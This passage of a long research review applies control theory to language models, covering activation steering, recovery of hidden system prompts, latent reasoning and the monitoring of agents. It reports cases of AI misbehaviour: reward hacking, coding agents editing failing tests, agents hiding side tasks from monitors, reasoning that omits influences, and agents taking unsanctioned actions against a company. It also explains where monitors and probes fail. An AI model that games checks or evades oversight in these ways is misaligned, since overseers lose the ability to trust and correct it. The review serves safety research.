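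Unfamiliar inputs can weaken the link further. Cheng and Amo Alonso used the method to make models continue English texts in Spanish. On texts like those used to train the probes, a language classifier gave Gemma-2-2b's continuations an average 0.91 probability of being Spanish. The average fell to 0.61 for proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.29 for computer code. The model often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The probe had been trained only to distinguish Spanish from English, so it may have classified other Romance languages as Spanish. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did much better on code, averaging 0.89 and 0.93.

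The method had little effect on fluency, which Cheng and Amo Alonso measured by perplexity. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns lower probabilities to the text's words. The steered texts stayed close to the originals, partly because the method does not change activations that are already acceptable.

### Feedback from layer to layer

Control engineers can treat a model's activations as the state and its layers as time steps. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary steering then corresponds to a proportional controller, whose correction is a fixed multiple of the error.

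Proportional control is known to settle short of its target. Suppose a heater supplies 500 watts for every degree that a room is below its target, and the room loses 1,000 watts to the outside. The temperature settles two degrees too low, because at the target the heater would be off. An integral term, which adds up past errors, removes this gap but tends to cause overshoot. A derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, reduces the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern across the layers of Qwen2.5-3B and of an untrained model with 150 layers. With proportional steering the error levelled off above zero, and with all three terms it ended near zero.

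However, the error in this scheme is the average difference between two sets of example texts. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) point out that the corrections are computed in advance, which makes the method effectively open-loop. It doesn't respond to the activations of the text being generated.

Their own method does. It measures the strength of a feature as v·z, where z is the current activation and v is the steering vector scaled to length 1. At each layer it adds

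u = (β\* − v·z) Kv,

where β\* is the target strength. The matrix K comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a method that goes back to Kalman and balances the remaining error against the size of the intervention. It takes into account how later layers will amplify or shrink each push. This requires a linear approximation of every layer. Skifstad and colleagues found that the approximations for different texts were similar enough to compute K once and reuse it, although the similarity was weaker in the middle layers.

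They also derive a bound on the error in the feature's strength. The bound depends on how far each layer departs from its linear approximation, which they estimated from the largest departure in a sample. It held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but a layer could depart further on an unusual text than on any in the sample. The bound also covers the calculation of only one token. The method can be applied again for each new token, but the bound doesn't account for the random draws between these calculations.

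The table shows results before and after steering. The toxicity test measured the share of toxic continuations and their perplexity. The truthfulness test used questions based on common misconceptions. The last column of its results gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, with the same steering.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | True answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
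| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2% → 0.2% | 9.0 → 12.3 | 51% → 73% | 52% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% → 0.1% | 6.7 → 8.4 | 47% → 66% | 65% → 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.3% → 0.1% | 8.3 → 9.0 | 55% → 81% | 79% → 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.7% → 0.2% | 8.6 → 8.8 | 57% → 87% | 83% → 75% |

Toxicity fell by a factor of between 17 and 43. Fluency dropped sharply in the smallest model, whose perplexity rose by more than a third. Steering for truthfulness led the two Qwen models to give more true answers about misconceptions, but lowered their scores on the exam of general questions by more than seven points.

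Feedback also seems to help in models that control robots. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that fixed interventions made robots worse at their tasks, while a controller that adjusted the intervention as the robot moved kept task success above the unsteered level. The controller had to be trained separately for each task, and the tests covered only a few concepts.

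Acting on activations or weights makes the unknown map from inputs to outputs less of a problem, because a developer can calculate roughly how a change will propagate through the layers. Developers still need experiments to learn how a feature's strength affects the text.

### Kalman's measures in Mamba models

Engineers can apply Kalman's ideas more directly to the fixed-size state h of Mamba-family models. In each layer,

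h(k) = A(k)h(k−1) + B(k)x(k)

y(k) = C(k)h(k),

where x(k) is the input from token k and y(k) is the layer's output. For a given text, the matrices are known numbers, so an engineer can calculate how a small change in x(k) spreads. It changes the state by B(k) times the change, the next state by A(k+1)B(k) times the change, and so on.

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses an "influence score" that sums the sizes of a token's effects on its own output and all later ones. If the state were a single number with A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 2 throughout, a change of 1 in a token's input would change its own output by 2 and the next two by 1 and 0.5, for a total of 3.5 over those three outputs.

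Mabrok and Zafari computed the score for three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. Recent tokens had the most influence, and influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers. Content words had more influence than words like "the" and "of" in only one of the models. The score rose with model size and training data, and Mabrok and Zafari call it a robust proxy for a model's capacity, but three models are weak evidence for that.

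The score measures sensitivity rather than controllability. A token that moves the state a long way in one direction gets a high score even if no token can move it in another. Kalman's rank test on the same matrices would detect the missing direction. But both calculations describe only one layer at a time and hold the matrices fixed, whereas replacing a token changes them. Kalman's test is therefore exact for a simplified copy of one layer, but it does not determine which texts an operator can get from the model.

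### Training as design of the plant

Changing the weights is the developer's most powerful option. In the linear model, this means replacing A, B and C instead of choosing u. Training changes the probabilities for every context before a run begins, but the weights then stay fixed. Disturbances during the run must be handled by other means, just as a pilot must still deal with gusts in an aeroplane fitted with a larger rudder.

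Nosrati and colleagues describe training on human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system, people's ratings are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. This is a fair description of training, where the weights are the state and each update depends on how the model has just performed. Amo Alonso and Pavone also treat weight updates as feedback, but as the slowest loop, which runs before deployment. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm usually scores a complete output before adjusting the weights, so the adjustment affects only later outputs.

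Suppose further training cuts an agent's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a step. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But if the agent follows a malicious instruction in an email at step 40, the training provides no further way to stop it at step 41.

Training can teach a model to notice and correct its own mistakes, so a trained model may well recover from them. But that ability is part of the plant's behaviour, and it works only if the model produces the right tokens. A developer could also update the weights during a run, but the weights would then be part of the system's state and the updates would be a control input.

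Amo Alonso and Pavone rightly conclude that training alone can't certify how a model will behave in situations that were not in its training data. The developer has to measure the model's reliability again after each round of training. Their broader claim, that changes to the weights can't take account of circumstances nobody listed in advance, is too strong, since models often respond sensibly to situations they weren't trained on.

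## Whether a model's internal state can be recovered from what it shows

A developer who steers a model's activations can measure them first, but a customer sees only the text that a service displays and has to infer everything else from it. The observability question is whether that inference can succeed. As with the systems Kalman studied, the answer depends on what counts as the state and what the observer can measure.

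Researchers have studied whether a language model's visible text can be used to recover the state behind it, such as a hidden prompt, and whether the model's activations can be used to recover the text that produced them. Both lines of work have produced encouraging theorems, but recovering a state as tokens or numbers isn't enough to explain what it means or predict what the model will do.

### A window that refills itself

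*Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the last c tokens in the context window, as *Taming AI Bots* does. At each step, the model turns the window into a vector of scores, and a rule uses the scores to pick the next token. That token is added to the window and the oldest token is dropped.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that both the scoring and the picking are deterministic. After t steps, an observer of the outputs can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state, and after c steps the whole state. With a window of three tokens and an unknown starting text, the observer's knowledge grows like this:

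| Step | New token | What the observer knows about the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | ?, ?, ? |
| 1 | rain | ?, ?, rain |
| 2 | is | ?, rain, is |
| 3 | likely | rain, is, likely |

The proof generalizes this table. It assumes nothing about the model except that each output becomes part of the state, so it would also hold for a program that strung words together from a fixed list.

The theorem establishes reconstructibility, not observability. If the starting windows "Tomorrow's weather forecast" and "My knee says" both lead to "rain is likely", the window is the same in both cases after three steps. Everything the model writes from then on is also the same, so the observer can never find out which window came first. Liu and colleagues get observability only by including the full starting text in the output, which leaves nothing to work out. Their headline claim that current language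 models are observable depends on this condition.

In Theorem 1, the output is the vector of scores, so the observer needs a deterministic rule to know which token came from it. An observer who sees the tokens themselves doesn't need this rule, because a sampled token enters the window like any other. Sampling becomes important when the observer tries to infer a part of the state that isn't displayed.

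### Hidden prompts that stay in the window

Many developers put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the conversation and don't show them to users. The harness includes these instructions in every call, so they never slide out of the context window. However long the conversation gets, the window still contains text that the observer hasn't seen.

Liu and colleagues model this with an extra slot that the user can't see, and analyse four designs:

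1. The slot holds one fixed token.
2. The slot holds one fixed vector that doesn't belong to any token.
3. At every step, software fills the slot with a weighted average of the vectors for the m highest-scoring tokens. The model thus receives information about the runners-up that never appears in the text.
4. The slot holds a running average, made up at each step of half the old content and half the new.

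In one experiment, researchers ran a model with 100 different hidden tokens, using the same user prompt and greedy decoding each time, and grouped the hidden tokens by the output they produced. If the system were observable, every group would contain a single token. In the third design, the user knew the slot's initial content but not m, which could be anything from 1 to 20. The table shows the largest group as a share of all candidates, for outputs of up to 100 tokens.

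| Content of the hidden slot | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| A vector rebuilt at every step | 80% | 30% |

The running average wasn't observable either. These are worst cases, so other outputs may have narrowed the candidates down much further. The ambiguity arises because greedy decoding shows only the highest-scoring token at each step, and a hidden token can change all the scores without changing which token scores highest. A shortage of possible texts isn't the cause, since GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 2.5 billion different two-token outputs.

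The percentages don't carry over to current services, because both models are old and weak, and a single hidden token is too different from a system prompt of several thousand tokens. A longer prompt probably leaves more traces in the output, but there are also far more long prompts to tell apart.

A user can also choose prompts that make different hidden states produce different outputs. Choosing inputs doesn't help with a linear plant, where the observer can subtract the effect of known inputs, but it can help a great deal with a language model. For GPT-2 with 1,000 candidate tokens, Liu and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the user prompt that made the outputs differ most. The largest group of indistinguishable candidates shrank to about 1 per cent of the total. Asking the model to print the first token worked less well. However, the optimised prompt consisted of vectors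 instead of words, so an ordinary user couldn't type it. Whether a better prompt could identify every hidden token remains open.

A hidden slot can also be designed to go unnoticed at first. Liu and colleagues computed vectors for the slot that made a model repeat its normal, harmless output for several tokens and then depart from it. When greeted with "Hi, how are you?", GPT-2 normally described itself as a student at Berkeley. With the altered slot, it again called itself a student but then asked for money. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards. Each vector was fitted to one user prompt and may not work with others. Even so, a user who has seen only normal output so far can't conclude that the hidden slot is harmless.

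### What sampling hides and reveals

When a model samples, a hidden prompt determines only the probabilities of the possible texts. One prompt can lead to many texts and one text can come from many prompts, which *PTP* (2026) calls "many-to-many". *PTP* trains a second model to work backwards from a response to a prompt. Sampling from this second model gives several different prompts that all lead the original model to similar responses. An observer therefore usually ends up with a list of candidate prompts, some more likely than others.

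Repeated sampling can reveal more than greedy decoding. Suppose one hidden prompt makes a model answer yes 90 per cent of the time when sampled, and another 60 per cent. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers yes with either prompt, so repeating the question doesn't help tell the prompts apart. With sampling, if 18 of 20 answers are yes, the first prompt is about 92 times as likely as the second, assuming both were equally likely beforehand.

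Having many outputs from the same prompt helps people who try to recover system prompts. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that a user of a web service can collect many outputs produced under the same system prompt, whereas someone who intercepts a reply to another user has only one.

More output is less helpful for recovering a hidden state that keeps changing. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight settings switches at random while a model generates text, and each setting steers the activations in a different direction. An optimal observer is given the switching probabilities and the exact token probabilities under each setting, and it updates its estimate of the current setting with Bayes' rule after every token.

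Suppose a system has two settings and an observer starts by giving each a probability of 50 per cent. If the observer then sees a word that is three times as probable under the first setting, the probability of that setting rises to 75 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that the setting switches before the next token lowers it to 70 per cent. The observer loses some certainty at every step because of these possible switches, despite knowing everything about the system except its current setting.

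Measuring more of a model's output makes its internal state easier to recover, just as changing the output matrix C can in a linear system. Some services return next-token probabilities as well as the token itself. Nazir (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a network to recover hidden prompts from these probabilities over several steps. In one case this raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17 to 60 per cent. A network trained on 16 steps recovered 5 to 27 percentage points more when given 32. System prompts were harder to recover than users' prompts.

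### From activations back to the prompt

An observer with access to the activations is in a much stronger position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, so the map from prompts to these activations is almost surely injective. This is the result that Mishra and colleagues extended to steering.

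This is surprising because individual steps in the network lose information. For example, many models subtract the average from each activation vector and rescale the result, which turns (1, 2) and (2, 3) into the same vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore concludes that language models are invertible for real inputs but not for arbitrary vectors. Prompts produce isolated points in the space of activations, and the theorem shows that two of these points almost never coincide. Steered activations, however, almost surely match no prompt.

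The theorem has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the context window are finite.
- The network's components are real-analytic, as in Mishra and colleagues' proofs.
- The initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

With random initial weights, the probability that two different prompts produce exactly the same internal state is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that although training changes the weights systematically, a gradient step almost never concentrates any part of the distribution of possible weights on the negligibly small set where two prompts match, whatever training data the step uses. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two words the same vector.

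They also checked six trained models for coincidences, where two different prompts produce the same activations. They found none among about five billion pairs, formed from 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activation vectors were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a coincidence was a millionth. For Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting 343 billion pairs coincided.

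Rounding on real hardware forces some long prompts to share an activation vector, but such pairs seem to be very rare. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none in its sample of prompts, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits it found a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues also designed the token-by-token search that Mishra and colleagues later applied to steered activations. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour. The search still works if measurement errors are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at each position.

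Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering a prompt needs the activations at every position in a layer. The activations at the last position identify the prompt in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that case to later work. They conclude that any company storing or transmitting activations is in effect handling its users' exact words, and argue that the same data protection rules should apply to activations as to text.

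Their result also creates a problem for Liu and colleagues, who define the meaning of a text as the set of all texts that give the same scores, and assume that there are many such texts. The model computes the scores from the activations at the last position, so if almost every prompt has its own activations, it probably has its own scores too. Each "meaning" would then contain only one text. A practical definition would have to group texts with similar scores.

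### What a recovered state leaves unexplained

Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as a sound basis for studying activations with probes, because a probe can't fail for lack of information. But injectivity also makes a successful probe less informative, because a powerful enough probe can extract the whole prompt from the activations and compute the answer itself, even if the model never does.

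Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a strong version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study a common test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. In one of their tasks, the network is given four items and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. One possible algorithm compares the items in each pair, then compares the two answers. A tester looks for the part of the activations that seems to hold the first pair's answer, replaces it with the corresponding part from another run, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

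To find that part, the tester needs a map between activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how complicated this map can be, any network that solves the task will pass the test for practically any algorithm. Their proof assumes injectivity, among other things.

One task in their experiments was to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. With a complicated map, language models with random, untrained weights passed the test perfectly, although they couldn't do the task at all. With linear maps, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect score. Simple maps therefore make the test more informative, but using them assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a complicated map will work on new inputs.

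A fluent description of a model's activations may likewise be little more than a description of its prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods in which a second model answers questions about the first model's activations. For comparison, it reconstructed the input text from the activations and gave only this text to an ordinary model, which matched the original method on half of the tasks.

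An accurate estimate of a hidden quantity may not be the best one for controlling the model. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) trained a small model on sequences from two independent random processes, for which the correct probabilities of the hidden states are known. The model's representation differed somewhat from these probabilities, and a probe's estimate could be closer to the representation than the correct probabilities were. For editing the model, matching its representation matters more than matching the correct probabilities.

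The same experiments included an intervention that disturbed an unrelated hidden quantity. It still reduced the error in the target from 25.0 to 4.8, compared with 3.6 for an ideal intervention on the target alone. Good results at the output therefore didn't show that the intervention had changed only its target.

Even apart from random draws and future messages, a recovered prompt isn't enough to predict what the model would do in a different context, because that depends on the weights, which aren't part of the state. If a model has learned in training to behave badly when it sees a certain phrase, and the phrase isn't in the context, an observer could recover every token and find no sign of this.

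### Services that hide or summarise reasoning

Some services show users only a summary of a model's written reasoning, or none of it. The hidden reasoning is part of the state while the model is writing its answer. If "is" were a hidden token in the three-token example, a user would know only "rain, ?, likely" after three steps. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this user, who may be unable to reconstruct the state. It does apply to the developer, who can record every token.

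A summary of a model's reasoning narrows down what that reasoning could have been but doesn't identify it. One coding agent might consider deleting a failing test and decide against it, while another never considers it. Both sets of reasoning could be summarised as "Fixed the bug and ran the tests". A customer couldn't tell which agent had produced that summary by analysing it more cleverly, and would need the original text.

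If the harness deletes the reasoning before the next turn, a customer who has seen everything else can reconstruct the current window, apart from any system prompt. The customer can't recover the deleted reasoning, except for what the answer reveals about it. Antsaklis and Michel give a similar example of a plant whose first step destroys part of the starting state, though its present state can still be determined.

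A reader can see all of a model's written reasoning and still not know whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Models that reason in vectors

A model can reason without words. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes models that reserve positions for "continuous thoughts". The model fills these positions one after another with vectors that correspond to no token, then writes its answer in ordinary text. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and the vectors are often called neuralese.

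Liu and colleagues prove that some models that feed vectors back to themselves are neither observable nor reconstructible. They do not show that this is true of every model with latent reasoning. Taken literally, the result conflicts with their Theorem 1, which allows any deterministic rule for what goes back into the window, because an observer who saw the score vectors could calculate the vectors fed back and rebuild the window. The result makes sense if the observer sees only words.

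A simple system that stores one number illustrates the problem. It multiplies the number by 1.2 at every step and displays "fine" while the number is below 1 and "alarm" otherwise. Starting values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 all produce "fine" for the first nine readings. The first "alarm" comes at the tenth reading for 0.2, at the fourteenth for 0.1, and never for 0. An observer who could see the number would know the starting value after one reading.

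Traces of old tokens can also remain indefinitely in the vectors that Mamba-family models carry from one token to the next. Nosrati and colleagues describe variants whose designers chose the matrices so that each layer passes Kalman's observability test. However, the test assumes that the observer sees the layer's output vectors. Users see only the text, which contains much less information, so much of the state of a model that passes may still be hidden from them.

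Vectors can be easier for a developer to recover than written reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* describes models that compute their continuous thoughts, which are vectors, without any random draw, so anyone with the prompt and the weights can calculate them again, apart from small rounding differences. Written reasoning is usually sampled, so a developer who saved neither the text nor the random seed can't get it back. But people can read written reasoning directly, while vectors have to be interpreted first.

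Attempts to interpret latent reasoning have had some success. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two such models and found that on logic problems they almost always gave the same answers without the latent reasoning. Where the latent vectors did affect the answer and the answer was correct, the expected reasoning steps could be decoded in up to 65 to 93 per cent of cases. A second method, which didn't need to know the expected steps in advance, found a verified chain of reasoning for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones, where an explanation would be most useful.

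The decoded text may also contain mistakes. The decoder trained in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) usually got the mathematics right but sometimes changed details, such as writing "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper treats these errors as inconsequential, which is reasonable for a maths exercise. If an agent were deciding whom to pay, a wrong name in the decoded reasoning could mislead anyone checking it.

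The concern now extends beyond small research models. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report is true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

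*What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) explains that when a model has to pass its intermediate results through ordinary language, people and weaker but more trusted models can read them. OpenAI can record the activations of its own models whatever their architecture, but it could lose a record of the reasoning that someone can check without first trusting a decoder.

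## What monitors can infer from text, reasoning and activations

A monitor is a component that reads and reports but cannot change what happens. It rarely needs to recover a system's whole state. Someone who runs a coding agent usually wants to know something narrower, such as whether the agent fixed a bug or just edited the failing test. Four kinds of evidence can help: logs of the agent's actions, its written reasoning, its activations, and direct checks of the files and systems it worked on. Like a sensor in a control system, each reflects only part of the state, and the monitor has to infer the rest.

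### Action logs and traces

Software engineers call a program observable if its logs, measurements and traces let them work out why it behaved as it did. A trace of an agent lists every model call and tool call in one task, with inputs, results and times. The harness records the trace, so whoever runs the harness can read or share it, even without access to the model's weights.

More logging helps a monitor infer part of a system's state only if the new readings depend on that part. A detailed trace can therefore leave a system unobservable in Kalman's sense, just as more readings of x₁ couldn't reveal x₂ in the two-component plant.

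Logs also have gaps. If an agent runs a script, the log contains the command that started it, but the script's changes to files appear only if other software records them. An agent with permission to edit its own log could remove entries. Even a complete log can leave an agent's purpose unclear. An agent that opens a file of passwords may need one for a test, or may be about to send the passwords to somebody.

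The agent's reasoning can sometimes settle such cases. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that received only actions with monitors that also received the reasoning. The reasoning helped when an agent wrote about a hidden side task that had left no evidence in its tool calls. The main experiments still used actions alone, because a monitor that depends on reasoning fails when the reasoning is missing or misleading.

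### Monitoring written reasoning

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) can be far more effective for detecting reward hacking than watching its actions and outputs alone. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. GPT-4o checked for it by reading the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during programming tasks.

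Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The reasoning is in language that people can read.
3. The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor notices harmful behaviour that the text reveals.
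5. The text improves detection compared with watching actions alone.

Recent models have weakened the first condition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said the model could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

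It is hard to say which of these models is easiest to monitor, because the companies use private tests and outsiders often can't read the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend letting qualified outsiders see the raw text and relevant details of the architecture. They also propose one published measure for each of the five conditions. None of the three companies reported all five measures, but each measure was reported by at least one of them, so the measures seem feasible.

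A monitor also has to be running. After OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions against the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them, but it wasn't switched on at the time.

### Whether the reasoning mentions what mattered

Researchers often test the third condition by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in between 39.7 per cent of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

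Models acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the hints that appealed to consistency, compared with 53.9 per cent of those that appealed to a user's opinion. A monitor that works well for one kind of influence may therefore miss another.

What a monitor can infer also depends on which text it reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are much shorter and nobody asked the model to list its influences. Whatever the reason, a customer who sees only the answer misses most of this evidence.

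*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same dataset and found that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of them. The rate was 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. However, the analysis counted a model as influenced whenever it gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Some models would have made the same mistake without a hint, and in those cases they had no influence to acknowledge.

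These percentages also depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a long plan to sabotage a program may be hard to carry out without written reasoning. The hint tests could therefore underestimate how much a monitor would learn about such a plan, at least for models that still need to write out their reasoning.

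### Probes on new kinds of data

Cheng and Amo Alonso used probes on a model's activations to decide when to steer it, but a monitor can report a probe's reading without steering. Only someone who runs the model and can access its activations can use a probe, which usually means the developer or a host of an open-weight model. A probe adds very little computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

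Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activation vector by fixed weights and averages the results over the prompt. It missed 13.7 per cent of short attack prompts and 99.1 per cent of long ones.

Averaging scores across tokens explains much of the failure. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and a positive average triggers an alert. A 100-token harmful request averages 5 on its own. If the same request is in an otherwise harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the typical length in the long-prompt test, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a completely harmless prompt.

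Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest score from any short stretch of text. The table compares some of their classifiers. The first three columns give the share of attacks missed, and the last gives the share of harmless long prompts flagged as attacks.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
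| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest score of single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The ten-token probe did well on long prompts despite being trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token caught every long attack, but long harmless prompts contain so many tokens that one often scored high by chance.

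Even a false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million long prompts, the ten-token probe would flag about 97 of the 100 attacks and about 12,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

One solution is to use a second classifier for doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

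These probes look for a topic in the user's request. Detecting deception by the model is a different task and may need more than one probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured performance as the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A single general probe raised this probability by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108.

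The second figure comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results, which a monitor can't do in practice. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible if the type of deception is known in advance. The probes were trained on honest and deceptive examples produced with a pair of instructions, and the choice of pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. A probe labelled "deception" may therefore detect little beyond the kind of deception its designers had in mind.

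### Checking the environment

Logs, reasoning and activations all describe the agent or what passed through its harness. A monitor can also check the result directly, for example by running the program, querying a database or comparing a bank balance with the agent's report. This requires access to the environment but not to the model.

Such checks cover only what somebody thought to test. A program can pass all its tests and still leak customer data. The evidence also arrives after the agent has acted, and it gives little indication of why the agent did so. A check can become useless if the agent can change what the check relies on, as when a coding agent edits the tests.

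Direct checks are still hard to replace because they can supply facts missing from the text. *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to show how much difference such a fact can make.

### A perfect predictor that lacks one fact

Corielli imagines a source that writes a string of 0s and 1s and is always in one of two regimes. In the alternating regime, each symbol is the opposite of the one before, while in the random regime, a fair coin toss decides each symbol. The source tends to stay in the same regime, but the string contains no label for the current one.

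Suppose the text so far is 0, 1, 0, 1. Given the first symbol, the alternating regime produces the other three with certainty, while the random regime produces them with probability 1/8. If both regimes were equally likely at the start and the source hasn't switched, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of alternation, a probability of about 89 per cent.

Let π be the probability that the predictor assigns to the alternating regime, and round it to 0.9. The predictor is perfect in the sense that it uses the text as well as possible. It expects the next symbol to be 0 with probability

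α = (1 + π)/2 = 0.95.

If the source is in fact in the random regime, the true probability is 0.5. Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits:

H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α).

The predictor's uncertainty is 0.29 bits, while the true uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Corielli calls the difference of 0.71 bits the sufficiency gap, because the text isn't sufficient to determine the real probabilities. More training can't close this gap, since the predictor already uses the text as well as possible.

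Raising the temperature doesn't supply the missing fact either. At a temperature of 2, the predictor's 95 per cent falls to 81 per cent, which is closer to the truth in the random regime. But the higher temperature would have the same effect in the alternating regime, where it would raise the error rate from 5 to 19 per cent.

What helps is a signal from outside the text, such as a database query or a person's report. Let γ be its fidelity, the probability that it names the right regime. If the signal reports "random", the predictor's weight on the alternating regime becomes

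q = (1 − γ)π / [(1 − γ)π + γ(1 − π)].

With π = 0.9 and a fidelity of 80 per cent, q is 0.18/0.26, or 69 per cent, so the predictor still assigns a higher probability to the wrong regime despite a correct and fairly reliable report. With a fidelity of 95 per cent, q is 0.045/0.14, or 32 per cent.

The weight falls below one half exactly when γ is greater than π, that is, when the signal is more reliable than the predictor is confident. A weaker signal still reduces the gap. The predictor's uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 0.62 with the 80 per cent signal and to 0.92 with the 95 per cent one, and it reaches the full 1 bit only with a perfect signal.

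The formula also gives the value of combining sensors. Each independent report of "random" multiplies the odds of the alternating regime by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/4 for a fidelity of 80 per cent. One report reduces the odds from 9 to 2.25, and a second reduces them to 0.56, which puts a weight of 36 per cent on the alternating regime. Two such reports are therefore nearly as good as one with 95 per cent fidelity. If the second report only copies the first, the weight stays at 69 per cent. Two monitors that read the same incomplete log may produce reports that are nearly copies.

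### What the toy model leaves out

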